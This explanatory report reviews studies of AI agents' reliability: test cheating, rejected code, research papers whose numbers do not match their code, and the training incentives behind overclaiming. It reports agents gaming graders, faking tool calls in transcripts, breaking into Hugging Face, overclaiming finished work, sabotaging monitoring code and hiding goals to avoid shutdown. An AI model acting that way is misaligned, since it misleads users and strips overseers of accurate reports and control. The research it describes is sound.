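| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop from the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is more than twenty times the lowest, though the model's behaviour is identical in all three. The middle option, dropping the cheating runs, is less neutral than it sounds because it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. Counting the runs as failures may be too harsh if Sol could have done some of those tasks honestly. But it gives the most useful figure for someone who wants the work done, because a model that steals the answer to a test hasn't written a working program.

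METR does not consider any of the three measurements robust. Based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, it believed that Sol was not far beyond existing models. It adds that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how much a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR writes that the review did not change its conclusions.

Cheating on a test can also cause harm outside the test. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The break-in grew out of attempts to game an evaluation's scorer.

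### Would the project accept the code?

Code that passes its tests without cheating may still not be good enough to use. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) tested this with four maintainers (the people who decide which changes go into a project) from three of the open-source projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, without being told who or what had written them.

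Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% became an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. On average, the models' adjusted scores were 24 percentage points below their automatic test scores.

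The result was about the same when METR also counted every change that a maintainer rated as more than 80% of the way to acceptable, so fussiness about finishing touches does not seem to explain the gap. The tests also do not seem to have offset the gap by rejecting good code. OpenAI warns that tests written for one fix can be too strict for other valid fixes, but when the maintainers reviewed failed changes for 27 problems, they found a wrongly rejected change for only one problem.

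The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection: the change didn't solve the reported problem, it broke other code, or it was verbose or ignored the project's standards. The Decoder noted that many of the rejections were for functional errors, not style. The mix of reasons varied by model. Most of the progress from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality, where GPT-5 was clearly weaker than Anthropic's models.

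Cheating was not one of the options, and maintainers often cannot tell why a change does not solve the problem. Sometimes the reason is clear from the code. A function that returns `year == 2024` was plainly built around its test, while one that omits the rule for years divisible by 400 looks like an ordinary mistake. A function that lists every leap year up to 3000 works for any date the company is likely to need, but a maintainer would still reject it. More hidden tests would catch the first two functions but not the third.

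METR's result doesn't establish the limit of what AI agents can do, because the agents had one attempt each, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after feedback. METR also thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. The changes were small, with the human versions averaging about 17 lines, compared with over 500 in an earlier and smaller METR comparison, so the gap could be quite different for larger jobs.

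The models in the study are also at least a year old. A newer benchmark, FrontierCode, grades code changes with hidden tests and a code-quality checklist. On its harder subset, Claude Fable 5 scored 29.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 13.4% and GPT-5.5 5.7%, according to Digital Applied (2026), a vendor's blog that cites Anthropic's system card. Newer models are evidently getting better at this, but the scores don't separate code that failed the tests from code that passed but still wasn't good enough.

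## How reliable is research and analysis written by AI agents?

Agents can get around the tests that usually come with software, but a research paper usually has no equivalent, so readers have to trust the author's account of which experiments ran and what they showed. When researchers gave nine agents a set of open scientific problems in 2026, 114 of the 135 papers failed an integrity check, mostly because the text did not match the code or records behind it. The newest models did much better than slightly older ones. Agents have also produced impressive mathematics, a field where a computer can check every step of a proof.

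### How a plausible analysis goes wrong

Suppose a power company asks an agent whether a new method of forecasting electricity demand beats the old one. The agent trains each method many times, because random choices in training make the results vary from run to run. It then reports that the new method has an average error of 4.3%, compared with 5.0% for the old one, and is better all year round.

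The 4.3% could be a real number from the wrong experiment, such as the old method's error in a test on fewer cities.

A reported improvement could also come from picking the best of many runs. Suppose the two methods are equally good, with an average error of 5.0% and a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points between runs. If the agent trains the new method 20 times and keeps the best run, that run will have an error of about 4.3% on average, because the best of 20 normally distributed results lies about 1.87 standard deviations from the mean. The new method would then look better by chance, even though the agent reported a real result.

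An agent could report correct numbers but draw the wrong conclusion, for example by testing only summer months and writing that the result holds "all year round". It could also overclaim by describing a winter test that it never ran, which a reader could discover from the transcript. Errors like the first are harder to find because the agent's files contain real experiments that resemble the ones in the paper.

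### Nine agents and fifteen open problems

For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists, mostly from US national laboratories, to take their own papers and propose follow-ups that nobody had yet published. The fifteen problems ranged from quantum computing to colour perception. Each AI agent received the original paper, its code and data, and a list of conditions that the follow-up had to meet. It had to return a new paper, the code and the logs, with no time limit. When an agent stopped, the researchers restarted it and had it review its own work, for up to five rounds.

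GPT-6 Astra, one of the nine models, then judged every submission four times against the scientists' conditions. Only 21 submissions passed the integrity check: 11 from Astra itself, 6 from GPT-5.6 Sol and 4 from Claude Opus 5.5. None of the submissions from the other six agents, which included Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, passed. No submission met all of the conditions, and only one was complete.

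In 90 submissions the paper did not match its code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the evidence, and in 68 the agent claimed work it had not done. Many submissions had several of these faults. Only two presented hard-coded results as computed ones. These faults occurred even though the agents' instructions required every number to trace to the logs.

In one case, Fable 5 planned to test four families of functions at two settings, but the program that launched the experiments included them at only one. The agent then wrote a second program to check that everything had finished, using the launch program's list instead of the original plan. The check reported "41/41" runs complete, although four planned experiments had never run. Lee and colleagues read the transcripts of 64 submissions and found this kind of lenient self-checking in 58 of them.

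To pass, a paper had to meet every one of about 18 integrity criteria. Even the weakest agents met more than half of them on average. But the strict pass mark does not fully explain the result, because the six agents with no passes still had none when Lee and colleagues lowered it to 90% of the criteria.

The exact pass rate also depends on the judge model. In a sample of 30 papers, a different judge passed twice as many. Lee and colleagues compared Astra's verdicts on some of the papers with the scientists' own views, and the two matched on all 41 comments about whether a paper had met its goal. But they asked the scientists about goals, weaknesses and scientific quality, so the comparison is weaker evidence of whether Astra judged integrity correctly.

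According to Lee and colleagues, 2025 models produced fabricated or invalidated results in roughly 80% of the coding-agent tasks in an earlier benchmark, MLR-Bench (2025). The failure rate in *Into the Unknown* was 84%, but the two benchmarks used different tasks and standards, so the similar figures do not show that models failed to improve. Newer models did clearly better within *Into the Unknown*. Opus 5 met 60% of the integrity criteria and Opus 5.5 met 90%, while Sol met 89% and Astra 98%.

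### Real numbers in the wrong place

An integrity failure could mean that an agent invented its results, or that it ran the experiments and described them badly. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani et al., 2026) examined all 540 of the judge's verdicts on the 135 papers to find out which was more common. Papers failed 52% of the criteria on whether the text matched the code, 38% of those on whether numbers could be traced, and only 1% of those on hard-coded values. Many of the discrepancies were small. One agent reported 400 rounds of training where the logs showed 320, and another reported repeating an experiment ten times when it had run it nine times.

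The team then checked 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand. Of these, 158 were results with the right source, 45 were settings or extraction errors, and 53 were unsupported. Of the unsupported numbers, 47 appeared in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run, and 6 had no source at all. The sample contained a higher share of easily traceable numbers than the papers did. After correcting for this, the team estimated that about four in five unsupported numbers came from the wrong source. The corrected figures also imply that roughly a quarter to a third of all reported results were unsupported.

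| What the agent reported | What the matching number in its files was |
|---|---|
| The error of a proposed method (0.045) | A standard deviation from a different run |
| The accuracy ("fidelity") of a proposed method (0.9992) | The result of the baseline it was meant to improve on |
| An average over three runs | The result of one run, or a different error measure |
| A multiplier for the cost of a quantum circuit (1.57) | The duration of one step, in seconds |

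To replace a fabricated number, someone would have to run the missing experiment. A misattributed number may only need correcting, because the right result may already be in another file. Alfaqeeh and colleagues think agents could avoid most of these errors by inserting values directly from result files instead of retyping them.

However, the difference may not matter much to someone deciding whether to adopt a method. Reporting a baseline's score as the new method's score is misleading even if the score is real. Misattribution may not be an honest error either. The labels record where a number came from, but not whether the mistake made the work look better, which would help separate apparent-success-seeking from honest error.

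Searching an agent's files for a reported number catches few unsupported numbers, because the files can contain thousands of numbers and almost any value turns up somewhere. In one submission, the value 0.1000 appeared 24 times, but never as the result that the paper described. A search found matches for between 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers in the team's samples. When the team changed the final digits of reported numbers so that they were certainly wrong, 88% of the altered values still had a match. A useful check has to establish which run produced the number. The team built an automatic checker that tries to do this by comparing the words around a number with the labels in the files.

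This high rate of chance matches also weakens the main finding. A number that an agent made up would probably appear somewhere in the files by coincidence, and the annotators could then have labelled it "wrong source". The four-in-five figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of how many unsupported numbers were honest mix-ups. The 1.57 in the table could easily be a coincidence. Still, the team found only a few matches with completely unrelated lines, and an agent could plausibly confuse a baseline with a new method.

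People misreport numbers too. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a 2016 study that recalculated about 250,000 statistical results in psychology papers and found at least one inconsistency in about half the papers. That study checked whether the numbers within a paper agreed with each other, so its rate can't be compared with the agents' rates.

### Reporting the best run

Tracing a number to its source does not help if the agent chose the source because it looked good. In InnovationEval, a 2026 study by Owen that Alfaqeeh and colleagues summarise, agents trying to improve machine-learning methods trained many nearly identical versions and submitted the best result for each dataset. They mentioned this only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts showed that they knew. Little of the claimed improvement remained once Owen removed the selection that the task did not allow.

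Picking a separate winner for each dataset is worse than picking one overall winner. If version 7 was luckiest on the first dataset and version 12 on the second, no single version achieved the combined score. A company that adopted the method would have to choose one version and probably get a score close to the average.

The judge in *Into the Unknown* failed papers on only 5% of the criteria about selective reporting. The practice may have been rarer there because about half the problems were exploratory and had no single score to maximise. The judge may also have missed some cases, because a selectively reported result still matches the code and logs.

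Other recent results suggest that agents fall short of a careful human analyst. In November 2026, Epoch AI, the research organisation that published InnovationEval, reported testing six models on real tasks from its own work. None of the models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met its standard for an employee.

### Good engineering and weak conclusions

An agent can also report every number honestly and still get the science wrong. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but not yet made public. One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when new data differ from the data that a model for tabular data was built to handle. Claude Opus 4.8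 had six days for each question, $3,000 of model usage and access to specialised processors. The human researchers then reviewed its papers as they would conference submissions.

The agents did all of the engineering themselves. They debugged their computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand, nine expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. Human help was mostly logistical, though the researchers also fixed a fault in the agent program, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing.

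The original authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. In the paper on detecting changed data, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they did not work, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed it, called this "a huge leap". The agent may be right that these signals failed, but that does not show that all others would.

The agents reached weak conclusions partly because they gave up on better ideas too early. In the persona project, the agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Each agent spent less than half of its budget for model usage. Their reviewing tools found many of the problems that the human reviewers later raised, including the logical leap in the paper on changed data. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats instead of trying a different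 approach.

Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking. The agents dropped their more marketable claims and reported negative results instead, and they supplied code to reproduce every number. InnovationEval found almost the opposite. The difference may be due to the task, since InnovationEval rewarded a higher score, whereas no single number could make a paper successful in the study by Kirgis and colleagues.

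Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written them, and they might have preferred their own approach to the question. But the scores were not borderline, and the team saw almost all of the same failures when it repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different agent program.

### Are agents more reliable when their work is easier to check?

Agents have done much better in mathematics. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) describes two prominent results from August and September 2026. The first concerns the Riemann hypothesis, an unproven claim from 1859 that all the important points where a certain function equals zero lie on a single line. An unreleased Claude model proved that more than 66% of them do, up from a previous best of about 42%. In the second, about ten thousand OpenAI agents produced a proof that the Navier–Stokes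 equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time when a smooth outside force drives the fluid.

Both proofs were checked with Lean, a program that verifies every step of a mathematical argument written in a formal language. Lean rejects any step that does not follow from earlier ones, so an agent cannot get a flawed proof accepted by wording it plausibly. This also makes it safe to select the best of many attempts. The Claude model began with more than 600 ideas, but the failures do not make the successful proof less valid. In an experiment with noisy results, the best of 600 attempts could look good by chance.

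Lean cannot check whether the formal statement means what people think it means. If someone accidentally includes two contradictory assumptions, a proof can pass every check and establish nothing of interest. People can also mistake a correct result for a broader one. OpenAI's proof covers fluids with an outside force, but most people who mention the Navier–Stokes problem mean the version without one. When Gusev and Bernal Neira wrote, mathematicians had not finished reviewing OpenAI's 166-page report, and part of the reviewers' job was to compare the Lean statement with the claim. The result on the Riemann hypothesis has more support because a separate proof by a different method later reached the same figure.

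Ease of checking probably explains part of the contrast with the papers in *Into the Unknown*, but there are other differences. The mathematical results came from unreleased models, and the ten thousand agents on Navier–Stokes worked for 88 hours. Human mathematicians helped condense and review the Riemann proof. Companies announce their successes and may not mention problems their agents failed to solve, whereas Lee and colleagues counted every attempt.

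Gusev and Bernal Neira ran their own groups of agents on theoretical problems in optimisation and physical science. They told the agents to verify results by proof or computation where possible, and to have a fresh agent review each one. They found no major scientific error in the part of the output they checked, but they estimate that a full review would take them months, so the error rate in the rest is unknown.

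OpenAI's figures for its own research suggest that agents do not consistently succeed more often at work that is easier to check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates a success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that runs finished models, although programmers can test code. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that agents succeeded in 69% of communication tasks and 58% of analytical ones. Some of these tasks are easier than others, and a vague standard may also make success easier to claim. TechRadar adds that work that appears finished can contain mistakes people have to correct.

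Many of the failures in *Into the Unknown* would also have been easy to check. Anyone with the logs could count nine repetitions instead of ten, or compare Fable 5's 41 runs with its original plan. The agents had the logs and several chances to review their work, but nothing stopped them from submitting a paper with these errors. By contrast, the proof checker Lean, which the agent does not write, accepts a proof only if every step passes.

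## Why do capable systems cut corners?

The leading explanation for careless work is that training rewards it. If a grader judges an agent by its report and misses most gaps, falsely claiming to have finished scores better on average than admitting the work is incomplete. Reinforcement learning then makes false claims more likely. OpenAI gave this explanation for false claims by its model o3. Agents may also run short of room for more text, fail to notice their own mistakes, or pick up careless habits from their training text. Some changes to training work well in small experiments, but recent models still mislead users about unfinished work.

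### When a false claim pays

Suppose an agent has left part of a job undone and must now write its report, which is all the grader will see. If the agent claims to have finished, the grader notices the gap with probability *d* and gives a score of 0. Otherwise the grader gives 1. If the agent admits the gap, it gets *h*, a score between 0 and 1. The average score for a false claim is

*d* × 0 + (1 − *d*) × 1 = 1 − *d*

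so claiming pays when 1 − *d* is greater than *h*. If the grader notices one gap in five (*d* = 0.2) and gives half marks for honesty (*h* = 0.5), a false claim earns 0.8 on average and an admission earns 0.5. The agent doesn't need to work this out. Over many runs, the training algorithm strengthens whatever scored well.

The harder a task is to check, the lower *d* becomes. The values of *d* below are only illustrations.

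| Task | *d* | False claim earns | Admission earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code with thorough hidden tests | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| A review of 40 files, judged by its summary | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| A research question on which experts disagree | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.5 |

On the research question, honesty would score better than lying only if the score for admitting failure, *h*, were above 0.95, almost as high as the score for finished work. But then the agent would have little reason to try. If it has a 40% chance of finishing and can still admit failure afterwards, trying raises its average score by 0.4 × (1 − *h*), which is 0.2 when *h* is 0.5 but only 0.02 when *h* is 0.95. Penalties are also harder to use when the grader catches few false claims. With *h* at 0.5 and a 20% chance of catching each false claim (*d* = 0.2), a score of −1.5 for those caught would cancel the advantage of lying. With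 *d* at 0.05, the score would have to be −9, and a grader that sometimes made mistakes would occasionally give that score to an honest agent.

In some training tasks, an agent may earn nothing for admitting failure. *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* gives the hypothetical example of a training environment with no simulated user to report to, where only finishing the task earns a reward. Developers can add impossible tasks, such as editing a file that does not exist, and reward the agent for saying they are impossible. But an agent usually discovers a missing file within minutes. If no training task turns out to be impossible only after ten million tokens (words or pieces of words) of work, the agent may learn to admit failure early in a run but never late. The essay also suggests that simulated users in training are sometimes sloppy and rarely consistent with one another, but acknowledges having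 no direct evidence for this.

### Other explanations

Learning to satisfy a flawed grader is called specification gaming. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* also considers goal misgeneralisation, in which the agent learns the wrong goal even though the grader made no mistakes. Perhaps the training tasks were so easy that the agent always did the work it reported. The reward would then never have distinguished finishing the work from claiming to finish it, and the difference would have appeared only when users set longer jobs.

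| Explanation | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|
| Specification gaming | False claims increase during training and are most common where graders miss the most |
| Goal misgeneralisation | The agent reports honestly on tasks like those in training and overclaims when the work becomes more tedious |
| Limits on context or length | Lapses cluster near the limit and disappear when there is more room |
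| Lack of ability | The agent also undersells its work at times, and clear information about a failure fixes the report |
| Imitation of careless text | Models pick up the habit from examples, even if no grader rewards it |

The largest collection of files in OverclaimBench filled only 76% of the smallest context window among the proprietary models, so lack of room does not explain why files went unread. But training may still have taught models to stop early on long tasks. Greenblatt writes in his Redwood Research essay that Opus 4.5 often declared a task finished just before its context window ran out, while Opus 4.6 tended to do so at perhaps 500,000 to 700,000 tokens, well short of its million-token limit. He thinks this is consistent with a habit learned in training, where long runs may have lost points or failed when they reached the limit.

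There is better evidence that agents sometimes fail to recognise a problem. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) concludes that agents honestly report a tool failure when they are told about it. Most of the made-up values it measured came from cases where the agent had to infer the failure because nothing in its input stated it.

That can't be the whole explanation, because agents also misreport failures they can see. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) gave six models 100 tasks in which a failure had already occurred and the record showed what evidence was missing. Across 3,600 responses, models given a structured reporting policy made far fewer false claims of success, and their answers mostly remained useful. The models evidently had enough information to report better than they did by default. The policy may also have prompted them to examine the evidence more carefully, so the result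 doesn't fully rule out a lack of ability.

An agent can make an honest mistake and overclaim in the same report. The OverclaimBench team gave a model a faulty mathematical proof and asked it to sign off on it. In the runs where the model approved the proof, it restated the faulty step correctly without mentioning the change. The team suspects that the model reconstructed a familiar argument instead of checking the one in the file. That would be an honest mistake, but the model also reported that it had checked the proof line by line and that every step was justified, when the faulty step was the only one with no justification beside it.

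Imitation could pass these habits from one model to the next. *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* describes an experiment in which researchers had a model solve Python problems with a prompt that allowed it to special-case faulty tests. They removed every solution that did so, then trained a model on the rest without the prompt. The trained model still cheated far more than it had before. Its training data contained only clean final answers, so it presumably learned the habit from the accompanying reasoning. The essay suggests that companies may have reused reasoning from older models in this way. But imitation does not explain why the older models started cheating.

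### What training does to honesty

The most direct evidence for specification gaming comes from OpenAI, which attributed o3's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded successful-looking attempts. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* cites this explanation but does not test whether the same kind of grading caused the overclaiming it measured in newer models.

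An older experiment shows how training can lower *d*. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns to produce answers that people rate highly. They trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. To imitate busy human graders, they based each program's reward on only the two simplest tests. They then paid people to judge the results, allowing three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

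Training raised approval by between 6 and 14 percentage points but barely improved correctness. People accepted wrong answers about the passages 41.0% of the time before training and 65.1% after it, when the reward came from a model of human judgements on that task. For wrong programs, the rate rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. These rates correspond to 1 − *d*. If an admission had earned 0.5, bluffing about a passage would have been a losing strategy before training and a winning one afterwards. (The models had no option to admit failure, so this is only an illustration.)

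The trained models invented more convincing evidence and wrote programs that were harder to read. One wrong program passed every test its human judge wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's wrong program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but was easier to catch. The judges spent slightly more time on the trained model's programs, so they were not trying less hard. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem rather than reinforcement learning as such.

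*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether training makes a model care what its grader wants. The team, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, changed what two copies of the same model believed about their graders by training them on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other copy's documents said the reverse. Each copy was then given a task that it could not complete without a restricted tool, and had to promise a supervisor not to use that tool.

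| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward completion | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. If o3 had been unable to keep its promise, its beliefs about the grader should have made little difference. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the team's shorter account, reports the same pattern in a second test, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports.

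These versions of o3 had received no safety training, so the percentages don't apply to the model OpenAI released. The trend also appeared only on some of the team's tasks. Still, OpenAI found that o3 and newer models reasoned more about grading and oversight as this kind of training went on. The method cannot separate apparent-success-seeking from scheming, because a model that wants approval for its own sake and one that wants it to gain influence later would both side with the grader.

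Learning to cheat on coding tasks may also make a model behave worse in other ways. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* cites a 2025 finding by MacDiarmid and colleagues that reward hacking learned in realistic coding training led to much broader misbehaviour. The Decoder's *OpenAI tests confessions to uncover hidden AI misbehavior* reports that some of Anthropic's models in such experiments hid their goals to avoid shutdown and sabotaged code meant to monitor them. Standard safety training removed the misbehaviour in chat-like tests but not in tests of agents.

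*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) independently reproduced the spread, with four or five training runs in each condition. Its training environment was built to produce reward hacking, so the experiment does not show how much ordinary training has the same effect. The result still gives developers a reason to fix test-cheating, even when the cheating itself is harmless.

### Changing the training

Since o3, OpenAI has rewarded models for admitting failure on impossible tasks, which raises *h*. The later GPT-5.6 models still misled the user in 93.6% of their incomplete OverclaimBench reviews, and in 48.4% they falsely claimed a complete review. OverclaimBench had no GPT-5.6 model without this training for comparison, so the training may still have helped. But the OverclaimBench tasks were possible, and a model that has learned to report a missing file may not have learned to admit that it stopped after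 31 files.

OpenAI's "confessions" method avoids the trade-off between admitting a gap and scoring well. After its normal answer, the model writes a confession about how it behaved, and the grader scores it only for honesty. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes the case for the method and compares it to an "anonymous tip line" that rewards the model for turning itself in and lets it keep the reward for the original bad behaviour (quoted in Willison, 2026).

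This removes a reason to lie in the confession but not in the report. A user would still receive the false report and would need to read the confession too. The method also depends on the model detecting what it did wrong. The Decoder reports that unclear instructions caused most of the failed confessions. The blogger abhishuoza reproduced the main results with a much smaller model and found that its confessions became more honest with training. They stayed honest even when instructions encouraged dishonesty, except under an explicit jailbreak (a prompt designed to defeat a model's training). However, they relied heavily on the model's ability to check its own work.

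Developers who expect some cheating during training can use inoculation prompting to try to stop it from spreading. They add a prompt that permits the cheating, so the model learns to cheat when someone allows it and not as a general habit. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small models cheated in nearly 100% of attempts with such a prompt and almost never after it was removed. *Shallow Beliefs* also found that inoculation reduced the wider misbehaviour, and that training environments that were harder to cheat did too.

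Greenblatt is less hopeful about inoculation in practice, because the problems he describes have persisted despite it and similar techniques. He says it also works less well when companies train on real customer sessions, which the agent completed without the inoculation prompt. Developers cannot always rerun those sessions with the prompt, because some actions are irreversible. The results in *Countdown-Code* also come from a narrow arithmetic task where cheating is easy to define, whereas overselling an analysis is not.

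A grader that can see the transcript is much more likely to catch false claims, which raises *d*. It could, for example, count the files the agent opened and compare the total with the agent's report. But if the grader gives one score for the whole run, a good score would also reinforce any bad steps. Process supervision scores each step separately. This should work well for unread files, but less well when every step of an analysis looks reasonable and the conclusion is wrong.

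Agents may also try to falsify the transcripts that graders read. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they expected the scorer to inspect their transcripts and tested ways of tampering with them. METR's investigation, cited in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts. A grader therefore needs a record that the agent cannot write to.

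### Will commercial pressure solve it?

AI companies have strong reasons to fix careless work, because customers dislike it and it slows the companies' own research. In April 2026, Greenblatt estimated about a 70% chance that within a year the behaviour he described would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer be one of the main obstacles to usefulness. He estimated about a 45% chance that it would be virtually eliminated. He was more confident that agents would stop quitting early for no good reason than that they would stop overselling their work.

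Both forecasts are about tasks that are as hard for future models as his were for Opus 4.5 and 4.6. A model that handles the old tasks perfectly but oversells its work on new, harder ones would not count as a success. The problem was still common in newer models tested on OverclaimBench a few months later, but those tasks were different and his one-year window runs until April 2027.

Greenblatt thinks similar behaviour is very likely to persist on the tasks that are hardest to check, where checking an answer may be nearly as hard as producing it. Companies could make their models good enough for commercial work by collecting better training data on tasks that are fairly easy to verify, or by focusing on goals they can measure, but neither would necessarily improve work that nobody can grade well. He thinks a general way to get models to carry good habits over to these tasks could mostly solve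 the problem, provided the models are not scheming.

Commercial pressure to fix a fault also depends on somebody noticing it. A customer who finds that an agent skipped nine files can complain or switch to a competitor, and the developer can turn the complaint into a training task. However, the same customer may be satisfied with an analysis that is plausible but wrong. If the developer then trains on customer ratings, the satisfied customer's rating will reward the wrong analysis.

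## How do small errors add up across institutions?

An error in one AI-written report usually harms only that report's users. But errors can build up when work passes through many steps, when people produce it faster than anyone can check it, when one organisation builds on another's report, and when many organisations rely on the same few models. In a Microsoft experiment, leading models damaged about a quarter of the content of documents over 20 edits. At one software company, however, developers doubled their output with AI while people checked a smaller share of it, and the share of changes the company had to undo did not rise. Harm to institutions is best documented in the courts. By October 2026, a public database listed more than 2,000 court decisions involving AI-invented material.

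### Errors along a chain of edits

If each step in a chain leaves a share *r* of a document's content intact, *n* steps leave *r*ⁿ. At 99% per step, 20 steps leave 82% and 100 steps leave 37%. The formula assumes that every step damages the same share of the content still intact and that nobody repairs anything.

In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) measured how errors add up in practice. Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, has 310 sets of real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. They used reversible edits so that they wouldn't have to judge every edit by hand. For example, a model splits a non-profit's ledger into one file for each type of expense, then, in a fresh session, merges the files back into one ledger in date order. A perfect model would recover the original. Ten of these round trips make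 20 edits.

A program written for each field scores the result out of 100 by comparing it with the original. In a recipe, it ignores a change from 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg but heavily penalises a change to 800 g.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits | Runs with a major failure by the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 50% |
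| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55% |

The best models lost an average of 25% of the content, compared with 50% across all 19 models. If the 25% loss were spread evenly, it would come to about 1.4% per edit.

But most round trips lost almost nothing, while a few lost 10 to 30 points or more. Laban and colleagues define a major failure as a drop of at least 10 points in one round trip, and these failures account for about 80% of the total loss. The loss also slowed over time. The three models lost about 5% in the first two edits, and at that pace they would have finished with about 60% of the content instead of 75%.

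This pattern makes early checks misleading. After the first round trip, only 6.5% to 14% of these models' runs had suffered a major failure, so a user who checked only the first results would usually have seen nothing badly wrong. The leading models' errors were also harder to notice, because these models mostly altered content, whereas weaker models mostly deleted it.

Models did worse on longer documents. GPT-5.4's final score was 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9 on documents of about 10,000. Giving four GPT models tools to read files, write files and run code lowered their final scores by another 6 points on average, although the agent program was basic. *DocOps* (2026), a separate document-editing benchmark, also found that agents did substantially worse when they had to keep track of changes over many steps.

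DELEGATE-52 does not show that ordinary office documents lose a quarter of their content, because nobody looked at the documents between edits and people do not usually split and re-merge the same ledger. Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes the work as a controlled evaluation and clarifies its claims. Models are also improving quickly. GPT-4o scored 14.7 after 20 edits, and GPT-5.4, a model from 16 months later, scored 71.5.

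Python code was the only field where most models (17 of the 19) finished with almost no loss. This fits the idea that training works best where a program can check the result, though Python is also much more common in training data than crystallography files.

### When output outgrows review

A reviewer between the steps can stop errors from accumulating, but only with enough time to find them. The number of defects that get through is

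missed defects = items × share that are defective × share of defects that reviewers miss

A hypothetical team produces 1,000 items a month, 5% of them defective, and its reviewers catch 80% of the defects. The team then starts using AI and produces 2,000 items a month with the same defect rate and the same reviewers. Each item now gets half as much attention, and in this example the reviewers catch only 40% of the defects.

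| | Items | Defects | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1,000 | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| After | 2,000 | 100 | 40 | 60 |

Output doubled, but missed defects rose sixfold. The reviewers caught 40 defects in each month, so a manager who tracked only caught defects would see no change.

To keep missed defects at 10, the reviewers would have to catch 90% of all defects, or the defect rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.8%. Either is possible, since an automated reviewer could help catch a larger share and a better model could make fewer mistakes than the people it replaced. The example also assumes that halving the time per item halves the share of defects caught, which may not be true if most defects are obvious.

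### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a software company told its engineers to use AI to double, within a year, the number of code changes they completed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company remained anonymous and took no part in the analysis.

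The average active developer submitted 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. AI accounted for only part of this increase. He et al. compared developers with colleagues in the same month, and their preferred estimate is that AI use multiplied output by 1.46. The changes also became larger, so developers were not simply splitting their work into smaller pieces to meet the target.

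The company's number of changes grew 3.1-fold while its pool of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%. Human reviewers commented on 39% of changes at first and 21% by the end, while the share they approved without a comment stayed at about half. By rough arithmetic, the number of changes that no human reviewed rose about ninefold.

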